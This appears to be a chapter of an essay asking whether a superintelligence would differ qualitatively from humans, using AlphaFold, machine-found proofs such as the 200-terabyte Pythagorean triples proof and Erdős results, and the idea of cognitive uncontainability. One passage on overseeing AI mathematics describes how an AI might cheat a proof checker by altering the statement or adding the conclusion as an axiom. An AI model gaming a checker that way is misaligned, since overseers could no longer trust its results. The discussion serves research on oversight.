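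Next, the network builds the shape. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts with all the pieces at a single point, and moves and turns them into place. The chain may break along the way, which lets every part move freely. The network then feeds the result back in and repeats the whole process several times. It also gives a confidence score for every amino acid.

DeepMind trained the network on experimental structures released up to April 2018, then on a mixture of those and the more confident predictions of an earlier version. Training took about eleven days. Jumper and colleagues report that predicting the structure of a protein with 384 amino acids takes about a minute on one graphics chip, and one with 2,500 takes about two hours, not counting the database search.

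### The 2020 blind test

Since 1994, researchers have tested prediction methods in a regular competition called CASP. Competitors receive only the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories haven't yet published. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* reports that until 2016 the methods improved slowly and couldn't predict the structures of hard proteins.

In 2020, the second version of AlphaFold predicted the position of a protein's backbone with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Both figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. In a later test on more than 3,000 newly published protein chains, none with a close relative in the training data, AlphaFold's median error was 1.46 ångströms. Jumper and colleagues conclude that its accuracy is close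 to that of experiments in most cases.

Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, as *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* notes.

### Twelve thousand years of laboratory work

DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute publish AlphaFold's predictions in a free database. It holds more than 214 million of them, according to *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution*. The Protein Data Bank released 17,589 new experimental structures in 2025. At that rate, laboratories would need about 12,200 years to produce as many structures as the database contains.

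The answer depends on whether we count structures or distinct proteins, because many experimental structures show a protein that somebody has already studied, perhaps with a different drug attached. Counting distinct proteins is stricter, and RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics* gives their number among each year's releases.

| Yearly rate | Structures per year | Years for 214 million |
|---|---|---|
| All structures deposited in 2025 | 20,974 | 10,200 |
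| All structures released in 2025 | 17,589 | 12,200 |
| Distinct proteins released in 2025 | 12,789 | 16,700 |
| Distinct proteins released in 2010 | 4,786 | 44,700 |

At $100,000 each, the 214 million structures would cost about $21 trillion to determine by experiment, which is roughly a fifth of what the world economy produces in a year. If each laboratory kept releasing structures at its 2025 rate, finishing in ten years would take about 1,200 times as many laboratories. Prediction therefore only saves time and money on a single protein, but producing all 214 million structures within a decade is something laboratories could not do on any realistic budget.

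This calculation overstates AlphaFold's contribution, because a known structure is already a good guide to the shapes of closely related proteins, and nobody would pay to determine them all. Human proteins give a better idea of how much knowledge AlphaFold added. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that after decades of work, experimental structures covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. By a looser measure of structural coverage, used in *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, AlphaFold raised the share from 48% to 76%. The number of human proteins with no structural information at all fell from 5,027 to 29.

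However, the calculation assumes that experiments would eventually reveal the shape of every protein. Some shapes have gone unsolved for years despite repeated attempts, and solving one of these became the best-known success of a computer game.

### What players managed with software

Before AlphaFold, the biochemist David Baker and his colleagues predicted structures with a program called Rosetta, which ran as a screen saver on volunteers' computers. In the interview *Protein designer David Baker*, he recalls that volunteers who watched the program wrote in to say they could do better. His group helped turn the program into a game, Foldit, in which players pull and twist a protein on the screen. Their score rises as the calculated energy of the shape falls, because proteins usually settle into a shape with very low energy.

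In an early test with ten unpublished structures, the best-scoring player models were more accurate than Rosetta's for five proteins and about as good for three. For the other two, Rosetta's models were closer but still basically wrong. In one of the successes, players had to unravel part of the protein, which made their score much worse before it got better. Rosetta tried some shapes along this route but discarded them because their energy was too high.

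The players usually started from a model that was already partly right. When they got only a stretched-out chain, they often had trouble finding the protein's shape. Even with good software, they were much better at correcting a prediction than at making one from the sequence.

Foldit players could still help where experts were stuck. The X-ray pattern from a crystal doesn't contain all the information needed to calculate the electron map, and crystallographers often fill the gap by starting from a model that is roughly right. For an enzyme from a monkey virus, this had failed "despite countless attempts", according to *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer*, until the players built a model that worked.

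*Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* reports a later competition in which players also built a more accurate model from X-ray data than trained crystallographers, students and automatic programs did. In *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers*, Petrides, Joosten and colleagues (2025) gave players 58 poor models from the Protein Data Bank. Starting from the players' versions improved the overall quality score in 43 cases. The fit to the X-ray data changed significantly in only eight cases, and got worse in four of those. Players in these puzzles were interpreting measurements, so the results are only weak evidence of how well people could predict a shape without any.

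### Describing a task by its result or its method

Laboratories could often determine a protein's shape before AlphaFold existed, so if only the result matters, AlphaFold just saved time and money for most single proteins. But if the task is to work out the shape from the sequence by thought, no person can do it for an ordinary protein.

Almost any machine looks qualitatively superior if the task is defined by the method used. No one can multiply two 100-digit numbers in their head in a second, but any patient person can do it on paper. AlphaFold's calculation is much longer. If the graphics chip performs about 10^15 operations in a minute, a person doing one per second would need about 30 million years to do them all.

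AlphaFold doesn't quite fit the description either. It uses related sequences as well as the protein's own, and Jumper and colleagues found that its accuracy drops substantially when there are fewer than about 30 of them. It also learned from structures that people had measured. If "from the sequence" meant from the sequence alone, AlphaFold would often fail too.

For someone who needs the shape of one protein to develop a medicine, the result matters more than how it was obtained. The method matters more to someone designing a new protein, who may want to compare thousands of candidate sequences before making any of them. A laboratory would have to make each candidate before measuring its shape, so prediction could save a small team enough time to attempt work it otherwise couldn't.

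### A tool or the other party?

People built AlphaFold, chose its task, and use it much as they use a microscope, though the comparison so far has treated it as separate from them. If it counts as a human tool, humans can now predict most protein shapes from sequences, and a superintelligence that did the same would have no qualitative advantage over them.

Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, emphasises that AlphaFold's success depended on decades of laboratory work. This makes the success look more like a human achievement, although a superintelligence would also learn from human work. But nobody wrote down rules for accurately predicting a protein's shape from patterns in related sequences. The network learned them from examples, and its designers can't make the same predictions without it.

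It seems reasonable to count AlphaFold as a tool that humans use, as long as we say so in advance and don't also use it as an example of what humans cannot do. Letting humans hand every task to a superintelligence would make the question trivial, but counting AlphaFold doesn't, because it does only one kind of job.

The DeepMind report defines superintelligence by reference to what a large group of experts could do in ten years with the technology of 2010. The experts would start without AlphaFold, and at the 2010 rate laboratories would determine the shapes of only about 48,000 distinct proteins in that time. Researchers did get from the technology of 2010 to AlphaFold by 2020, but they benefited from faster chips and larger sequence databases that many other people produced in the meantime, so it is unclear whether the experts could have managed it alone. If they could, then humans with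 2010 technology were already able to find protein shapes indirectly, by first building a tool like AlphaFold.

### Answers without an explanation

Long before AlphaFold, biologists knew some of the reasons why proteins fold. Oily amino acids tend to end up on the inside, away from water, and weak attractions called hydrogen bonds help hold the shape together. But biologists couldn't calculate from these principles how a particular chain would fold. AlphaFold predicts the shape without providing that calculation. *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era*, a 2025 review, still treats the folding code as something AI has yet to decipher.

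Jumper and colleagues looked inside the network by training extra components to show its predicted shape at 192 successive stages. For some proteins, the final shape appears almost at once. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network keeps rearranging large pieces for most of the process. These stages don't show how a real protein folds, since no real chain starts with all its amino acids at one point or breaks apart as it folds. The network also places hydrogen bonds well, although nobody gave it a formula for scoring them. It may have learned some of the physics in a form that people can't yet interpret.

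Scientists have therefore mostly received answers about folding rather than explanations of it. Those answers can still teach them a great deal, because an enzyme's shape often suggests how it works. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024) reports that AlphaFold has raised deep questions about why we do science. A reliable shape may be enough for a drug designer, but most of the work of explaining why the chain folds that way remains.

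### What still needs an experiment

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with other kinds of molecules. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes ESMFold2, an AI tool used to build an open atlas of predicted proteins that goes far beyond AlphaFold's. *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (Randolph, August 2026) explains that AlphaFold had largely done what DeepMind built it for and that outside researchers were already continuing the work.

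Predicting how proteins join together is much less reliable. Most proteins work in groups, and AlphaFold 2 is weak on those whose shape depends mainly on contact with a different protein. *AlphaFold Database now includes millions of protein complex structures* (2026) reports that the database gained 1.7 million predicted pairs of identical proteins in March 2026. The researchers had calculated 30 million combinations and added only the high-confidence predictions. A low confidence score may mean that two proteins don't bind, or that they bind in a way AlphaFold can't predict, and an experiment can distinguish the two.

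Many proteins also change shape as they work, but AlphaFold 2 aims to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, so a single prediction may miss the shape that matters for a drug. Even a perfect prediction method can't correct an error in the sequence it is given. Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues (2025), in *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database*, found that 631 of the database's 20,504 full-length human entries conflicted with newer sequence records. Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025*, describe an update that has since aligned the database with the June 2025 records.

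AlphaFold's confidence scores help researchers decide which predictions to trust. Across 10,795 protein chains, the correlation between confidence and actual accuracy was 0.76, so a prediction with a high score can still be wrong. Fully checking a prediction means determining the structure in a laboratory, which can take as long as it would without AlphaFold. It is often quicker, though, because a good prediction can serve as the rough model that crystallographers need to interpret their X-ray data, as the Foldit players' model did for the monkey virus.

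## Mathematical proofs found by machines

A computer can often check a mathematical proof line by line, whoever wrote it and even if no one understands it, whereas confirming a protein's shape can take as much laboratory work as finding it. This makes it easier in mathematics to ask separately whether humans can find a result, check it and understand it. In 2026, AI systems began to solve well-known mathematical problems that no human had solved.

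### Colouring numbers red and blue

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether the whole numbers can each be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that they can't. Such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

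There are 2^7825 ways to colour 7,825 numbers with two colours, or about 10^2355, so no computer could try them all. Heule and colleagues used a program called a SAT solver, which can rule out huge numbers of possibilities at once.

They first made the problem smaller. If a number belongs to only one triple, you can choose its colour last to keep that triple from being all one colour, so you can set the triple aside. Applying this rule repeatedly left 3,745 numbers and 7,336 triples. Swapping red and blue everywhere turns one good colouring into another, so they also fixed the colour of one number, 2,520, which halved the search.

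The solver then guesses some colours and works out what follows. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 has to be blue. If 12 is also blue, 13 has to be red, because 5, 12 and 13 form a triple. Sooner or later some number can be neither red nor blue. If this happens after 30 guesses, the solver can discard all of the roughly 2^3715 colourings that begin with those guesses. It also stores the reason for the contradiction as a new rule, so it doesn't repeat the mistake elsewhere.

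The search time depends heavily on which number the solver guesses next. Heule and colleagues expected the search to take 300,000 hours of processor time with the standard method of choosing that number. They adjusted the method by hand for this problem, which cut the total to about 35,000 hours. They divided the search into a million parts and ran it in parallel on 800 processor cores, finishing in about two days.

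### A proof of 200 terabytes

Anyone can show that a colouring exists for 7,824 by producing one, and a computer can check it in a second. To show that no colouring exists for 7,825, the solver had to record its deductions, which came to almost 200 terabytes. At one character per byte and 3,000 characters per page, that is about 67 billion pages. Someone who read a page a minute, day and night, would need about 127,000 years to read them all.

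A separate program checked the proof in about 16,000 hours of processor time. Heule and colleagues also published a 68-gigabyte file that lets anyone regenerate the proof and check it again. People had to make sure that the solver was working on the right problem, but the program that translated Graham's question for the solver is only 19 lines long.

Heule and colleagues say that such proofs are, to a human, "a giant heap of random information", but they did extract an explanation of the last step. Once the colour of 2,520 is fixed, 2,304 of the numbers have the same colour in every good colouring of 1 to 7,824. Among them, 5,180 and 5,865 always have one colour, and 625 and 7,800 always have the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 cannot have either colour. You can check the two triples with a pocket calculator, but the reason those four numbers must have those colours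 is somewhere in the 200 terabytes. Nobody knows whether a proof short enough for people to read exists.

At a billion operations per second, the search took about 10^17 operations. One person doing one operation a second would need four billion years, and eight billion people dividing the work perfectly would need about six months. No individual could have found this proof or checked it by hand. But people wrote the solver and understood how it worked, so it seems fair to count the solver as a human tool and the theorem as a human achievement.

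### Why a faster computer is not enough

A computer that had tried 10^18 colourings every second since the Big Bang would by now have checked all the colourings of about 118 numbers. A computer a million times faster would have reached only about 138, because each additional number doubles the work. A superintelligence that searched in the same way as us, only faster, would therefore get hardly any further.

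The table compares this with a method that needs n³ steps for a problem of size n, on a computer that does a billion steps per second.

| Size of problem, n | Time for n³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 millionth of a second | 1 millionth of a second |
| 50 | 0.1 thousandths of a second | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 thousandth of a second | 4 × 10^13 years |
| 1,000 | 1 second | 3 × 10^284 years |

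A problem is in the class P if some program can solve every case of it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the case's size n, such as n³. A problem is in the class NP if a program can check a proposed solution that quickly, even if there is no quick way to find one. For example, the problem of deciding whether a given list of triples has a good colouring is in NP, because a program can check a proposed colouring by going through the list.

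Heule and colleagues point out that one can translate any problem in NP into the form that SAT solvers accept. A fast method for solving problems in that form would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, meaning that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

Finding a proof is also a search of this kind. Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a given length is a problem in NP, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are about 10^79,765 texts as long as an 18-page paper. A mathematician has to find a proof by considering only a tiny fraction of them.

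A small difference in how well two mathematicians choose which ideas to try can greatly change how long a proof takes. Suppose a proof has 80 steps, and each complete attempt takes a minute. A mathematician who has to consider 1.2 ideas per step on average faces about two million combinations, which take about four years to try. One who has to consider two ideas per step would need 2 × 10^18 years, and even eight billion such people working together would need almost 300 million years. Real research isn't this mechanical, because people notice early on that an approach is failing. But the example shows how a difference in efficiency at each step can become a qualitative gap, where one side can't finish at all under any realistic limit on time and people.

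### What P and NP do not tell us

P and NP describe how the work grows in the hardest cases, but most cases people care about are easier. Engineers routinely use SAT solvers to check computer chip designs, and the colouring problem took two days even though the colours of thousands of numbers were undecided when the search began.

The classes also concern exact answers. Adding 7,825 in either colour to a good colouring of 1 to 7,824 makes at most seven of the 9,472 triples all one colour, because 7,825 belongs to only seven. Graham's question required a perfect colouring, but in many practical problems, such as planning delivery routes, an answer this close to perfect would be good enough. And someone who keeps finding slightly better answers than a competitor can build a large lead without solving a hard case exactly.

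Even the belief that the hardest cases need exponential time may be wrong. Genewein and colleagues list, among recent AI results, candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that no method can solve a standard form of SAT in much less than exponential time. If one holds up, some searches could be shorter than computer scientists have assumed, though P would not necessarily equal NP.

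### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians normally write proofs in ordinary language, leave out steps they consider obvious, and rely on other experts to find mistakes. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in which every step has to be explicit. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, you write the numbers as 2k and 2m and show that their sum is 2(k + m). A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, the axioms and what has already been proved.

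People still have to check that the Lean statement means what they intended. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes an earlier project in which an AI agent resolved nine statements taken from problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied. One problem asked about the "density" of a set of numbers, a word with several possible meanings, and the kernel cannot determine which one Erdős intended. The agent disproved the statement for one meaning and proved it for another, and a third is still open.

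Writing a proof in Lean can also take much more work than finding it. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be one unit apart. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's library.

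### Problems that no human had solved

If humans have already solved every problem on a test, a perfect score shows only that the AI can do what humans can do, perhaps faster or more cheaply. The AI may also have seen the solutions during training. If it solves a problem that no human has solved, it can't have remembered a complete solution, and it has done something no human had done before.

Testing AI systems on unsolved problems is difficult because there is no known answer to check their work against. Some earlier tests used only problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding a network with certain properties, but most unsolved problems require proving a general statement. The proof checker Lean makes it possible to test AI systems on these too.

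Epoch AI built a test for AI models with Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who keeps a catalogue of more than 1,200 Erdős problems. From the 652 that were still open in August 2026, Bloom chose those he considered most interesting and difficult. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The models have to prove or disprove 68 Lean statements of these problems. Epoch AI took 50 of the statements from a Google DeepMind library and had an AI write the other 18, which Bloom reviewed. Each of the five models tested got one attempt at each statement, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two statements, and the other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, resolved none.

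In less systematic attempts with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra resolved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

| Problem | Result, roughly | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums can be packed more tightly than Erdős thought | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Infinite networks that are close enough to two-colourable never need more than three colours | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
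| 126 | Adding pairs of numbers from a large set always produces many different prime factors | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | A network with enough links contains every branching pattern of a certain size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Every fraction from 1 up to 2 describes how densely some type of network can be linked | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931. Erdős conjectured that if the subsets of a set of n positive whole numbers all have different sums, the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. The best previous general construction got the largest number down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the largest number can be below any fixed positive fraction of 2ⁿ when n is large enough, although its proof doesn't show how large n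 has to be.

Lean confirmed all five results, but Adamczewski and Bloom say that mathematicians have not yet properly "digested" them. Bloom has started with the proof for problem 1, which is about tables of numbers. While trying to understand it, he found he could restate it in terms of regular grids of points, which seemed more natural to him, and he has published a detailed sketch.

GPT-6 Astra failed on the other 63 statements, most of them several times. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a large batch of proofs that OpenAI had published earlier that month. A dozen statements that GPT-6 Astra had failed on in August were therefore solved two months later. Failed attempts are weak evidence that a problem is beyond AI, and equally weak evidence that it is beyond humans.

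### A flow that breaks down

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that become infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had proved that this can happen. Genewein and colleagues describe the result as a proof for the "forced" problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The official statement of the prize problem allows such a force.

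About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier-Stokes proof for 88 hours. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that another AI model then took 17 hours to write it in Lean. The Clay Institute had not accepted the proof when OpenAI announced it. Two weeks later, though, mathematicians told NPR that the Lean code had passed its checks and that the mathematical community considered the proof correct (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

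Experts did not yet understand the proof. The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano said that the 166-page paper "doesn't teach us much" because it doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine and how the ideas fit together. James Maynard at Oxford had also found it very difficult to get any human understanding from it. Experts usually become confident that a proof is correct by understanding it. They were confident in this one within weeks, but expected that it would need serious rewriting before they could understand it.

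Maynard said that the point of solving the problem had been to gain understanding as well as an answer. The Navier–Stokes equations already work well in engineering, and mathematicians hoped the problem would lead to tools for complicated flows such as turbulence. A correct proof that nobody can follow does little to provide those tools.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, arranged in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the claims about famous questions include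 a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems.

A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because one contained a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse) and the other two relied on it. It also corrected 14 others. Lean would catch a sign error that breaks an argument, but much of the collection has no Lean version. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had one. Counting manuscripts gives a lower figure. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reported that, two days after publication, 162 of the 722 had been checked in Lean.

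For the rest, human experts have to read the proofs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most to be correct or repairable, but expects some to have errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his area. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. The writing also varies widely. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, and a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

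Sutherland would also like OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without them, it is hard to tell whether the model can solve most problems of a certain kind or only the occasional one that happens to suit it.

Several mathematicians suspected that the model itself had come up with some of the questions, which were so specialised or contrary to expert opinion that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not respond when asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model may be doing more than solving problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is often the harder part of research, and that their test doesn't measure it.

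### Beyond humans, or not yet reached?

None of this shows that humans couldn't have found these proofs, since they may never have tried the approaches that worked. The history of a problem gives some indication of whether they could have, because it shows how hard people tried, how close they came and whether they were missing an idea.

Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved early on had attracted little effort. Bloom says that many were obscure, that mathematicians had forgotten them until his website made them popular, and that the solutions were straightforward variations on familiar techniques. The unit distance conjecture is a much better candidate for something humans could not do, because mathematicians had written numerous papers about it over about 80 years. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who had himself tried and failed to disprove it, told reporters that he was impressed,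 according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Even so, the argument fits into 18 pages, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims that it has already inspired further work.

The ideas in a proof can also show how close humans were to finding it. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems, and Lean had verified every step. Scientific American reported that experts found that two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The proofs are still correct, but this suggests that humans were closer to solving those problems than OpenAI's announcement implied. In problem 74, Erdős and his co-authors suspected that a certain kind of infinite network existed. GPT-6 Astra proved that it doesn't, using an argument that Bloom describes as elementary. People may have missed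 the argument because they were looking for an example of such a network instead of trying to prove that there was none.

Humans were evidently close to solving the Navier–Stokes problem. The mathematician Martin Hairer said everyone agreed that it would be the next Millennium Problem to be solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were working towards a solution with AI tools, and OpenAI began its own effort after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI knew more about his and Alpöge's approach than it admitted, but OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs.

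The amount of work the agents did was also within human reach. They produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 100 billion words. If a mathematician thinks at 150 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year, that is about 5,400 years of work, so a thousand mathematicians would need five to six years. A word of human thought may be worth more or less than a word from an agent, but the estimate suggests that the agents' main advantage was speed, since they finished in four days. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), also describes a problem of speed, warning that even a rumour about someone's work can now trigger a huge AI effort that overtakes it.

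A better test would be to keep a solution secret. Suppose an AI resolved a famous conjecture in Lean, independent checkers confirmed the result, and nobody else learned whether the conjecture was true. A large group of experts could then work on it for ten years without AI. The gap between the experts and the AI would be one of efficiency if they solved it, but qualitative if they failed, at least for a group of that size working for that long. Nobody has run this test, and most mathematicians would hate to have a known answer withheld for ten years.

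The evidence so far suggests that humans could eventually have found most of the results that experts have examined closely. It is much harder to judge the hundreds that hardly anyone has read. In 2016, a program that nobody would call intelligent produced a 200-terabyte proof, which is still the clearest example of a proof beyond any unaided person.

### Accepting results that nobody could have found

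People can supervise an AI system in mathematics without being as good at mathematics as the system. If they can state the problem correctly and trust the checker, they can safely accept a proof that they could neither have found nor followed, even if they don't trust the AI. Epoch AI's test uses a checking program designed to withstand an AI that tries to cheat, for example by proving a slightly different statement, changing the meaning of a term or adding the conclusion as an axiom. A bug in the checker could still let an error through, but people can concentrate on finding bugs in that one program instead of examining every proof.

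The method works only for claims that people can write down exactly. Engineers can prove that a chip's design adds numbers correctly, but this doesn't guarantee that the factory will build it without faults. Claims such as "this medicine is safe for pregnant women" or "this law will reduce poverty" have no formal statement to prove. Trials and experience can provide evidence, though often slowly, and some harms appear only after years.

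Without a formal check, people have to rely on experts, who have limited time. In one test, AI systems wrote proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI, which took part, acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in a later round, thirty referees were available to judge 39 proofs, and each proof needed two or three of them. Experts would have to repeat this work for every new AI system. Most of the work people want from advanced AI, such as running a company or advising a government, is more like those 39 proofs than like a proof in Lean, and experts may not even agree on what a good result would be.

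## An air conditioner shown to a tenth-century builder

When an AI proposes a plan for the physical world, no program can confirm it the way Lean confirms a proof. People have to judge the plan by what they know, which may be too little. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on a website where the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas, gives the example of people in the 11th century who want to cool a house. They would understand a proposal to run river water over nearby surfaces. But if they saw only a sketch of an air conditioner, with no explanation or demonstration, they wouldn't recognize it as a good solution, and neither would a tenth-century builder.

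### How the machine cools a house

Heat flows by itself from warmer things to cooler ones, so on a hot day it flows into a house. An air conditioner moves it back out by circulating a fluid through a closed loop of pipe that is partly indoors and partly outdoors.

An air conditioner relies on two facts. A gas gets hotter when you compress it and colder when it expands, which is one reason a bicycle pump warms up in use. A liquid absorbs heat when it evaporates, as sweat does, and the vapor releases that heat when it condenses. The temperature at which a fluid boils or condenses rises with pressure. R-134a, a common cooling fluid, boils at about 5°C under 3.5 atmospheres and about 50°C under 13.

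Indoors, the fluid is at low pressure, so it boils at 5°C and takes heat from the warmer air in the room. A compressor then squeezes the vapour until it is hotter than the air outside. Outdoors, the vapour gives up its heat and condenses at about 50°C. The liquid then passes through a narrow valve into the low-pressure part of the loop. Some of it evaporates at once, which cools the rest to 5°C, and the cycle starts again.

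The builder would see a sealed pipe and a pump, with no wind or cold water coming in. If he knew that pumps get warm, he might expect the machine to heat the house. Even if he drew the exact design by accident, he would have no reason to build it.

### Facts and concepts the builder could have learned

Arbital uses the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for an agent that can succeed by using facts we don't know, in ways we couldn't have invented and wouldn't recognise as promising even if we saw them in advance. A chess program is unpredictable in a weaker sense. Deep Blue's opponents can't predict all its moves, since otherwise they could play as well as it does, but they know all the rules of chess and can recognise checkmate. In noughts and crosses, even a perfect player can't beat someone who knows the basic strategy.

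How much an agent can surprise us depends on the agent and on how well we understand the subject. Chemists understand chemical reactions well enough to be confident that no recipe of ordinary reagents will turn lead into gold, whoever proposes it. Nobody understands human psychology that well, so a plan for persuading people is much more likely to work in a way we didn't expect.

Someone may fail to recognise a good plan because they do not know a fact, because they lack a concept that a teacher could explain, or because the plan depends on a concept that no human could acquire. The builder did not know that compressing air heats it. He could have learned this in a minute from a fire piston, a tube in which a sharp push on a plunger makes the air hot enough to light tinder.

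The builder also lacked some concepts, such as the difference between temperature and amount of heat. Melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer, which is puzzling if you think the two are the same thing. The chemist Joseph Black worked out the difference around 1760. Schools now teach it, and mechanics use it to repair air conditioners. Their brains are no different from the builder's in any way that matters here, so he could presumably have learned it too.

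The builder's example shows that an agent needs only better knowledge, not a different kind of mind, to make plans we can't judge. If a superintelligence discovered several centuries' worth of physics before we did, we would be in the builder's position, even if schools could later teach every new idea. The example doesn't show that any idea is beyond human understanding, since humans did invent the air conditioner about 900 years later.

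### Concepts that no human could acquire

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the best-known argument for the third possibility in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property. A monkey's mind is closed to the property of being an electron, though electrons are just as real for monkeys as for us. He sees human minds as biological products with strengths and blind spots, so he thinks we should expect them to be closed to some properties too.

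He borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between "problems", which human minds are in principle equipped to solve, and "mysteries", which systematically elude us. Chomsky compares this with language, where the inborn structure that lets a child easily learn any human language also keeps children from learning other possible languages in the normal way. Chomsky thinks an ability this strong will always come with limits.

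McGinn's main example of a mystery is how the brain produces consciousness. He argues that some property of the brain must explain it, but that we can look for that property only through introspection and the senses. Introspection tells us what pain is like but nothing about neurons. Through the senses, we perceive the brain as an object with parts arranged in space, and no arrangement of parts seems to explain why anything hurts. Scientists can form ideas of things they can't perceive, such as molecules, but McGinn says they do so by extending what they can perceive, for instance by imagining very small objects. He also says that explaining physical observations will only ever require more physical properties.

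If McGinn is right, greater intelligence alone wouldn't solve the problem of consciousness. He writes that our descendants would remain stumped however large their frontal lobes became, as long as they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. He also distinguishes relative closure, where some other kind of mind could solve the problem, from absolute closure, where no possible mind could. A superintelligence could succeed where we can't only if the closure is relative, because absolute closure would apply to it too.

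Rees draws a similar conclusion from apes. In the interview *Thinking space* (Coppen, 2011), he says that a chimpanzee "isn't aware of the problems of quantum theory" and that some aspects of reality may escape us in the same way. He expects people to reach such limits first in trying to understand very complex systems, above all their own brains (Rees, 2010, *In the beginning*). He also expects whatever comes after us to face its own mysteries, which we cannot imagine.

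Deutsch replied that an artificial device could let humans think the aliens' thoughts. In *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding*, Rees (2014) answers the related objection that there is no limit to what is computable. He says that being able to compute something isn't the same as grasping it. Someone who has learned the right geometry can picture a circle from its equation, but nobody could picture the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape, from the short rule that generates it. A computer can easily draw it. The example supports his distinction, but it is a weak example of something beyond human understanding, because people understand the shape quite well once they have seen it drawn.

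### Why Dennett rejects the comparison with animals

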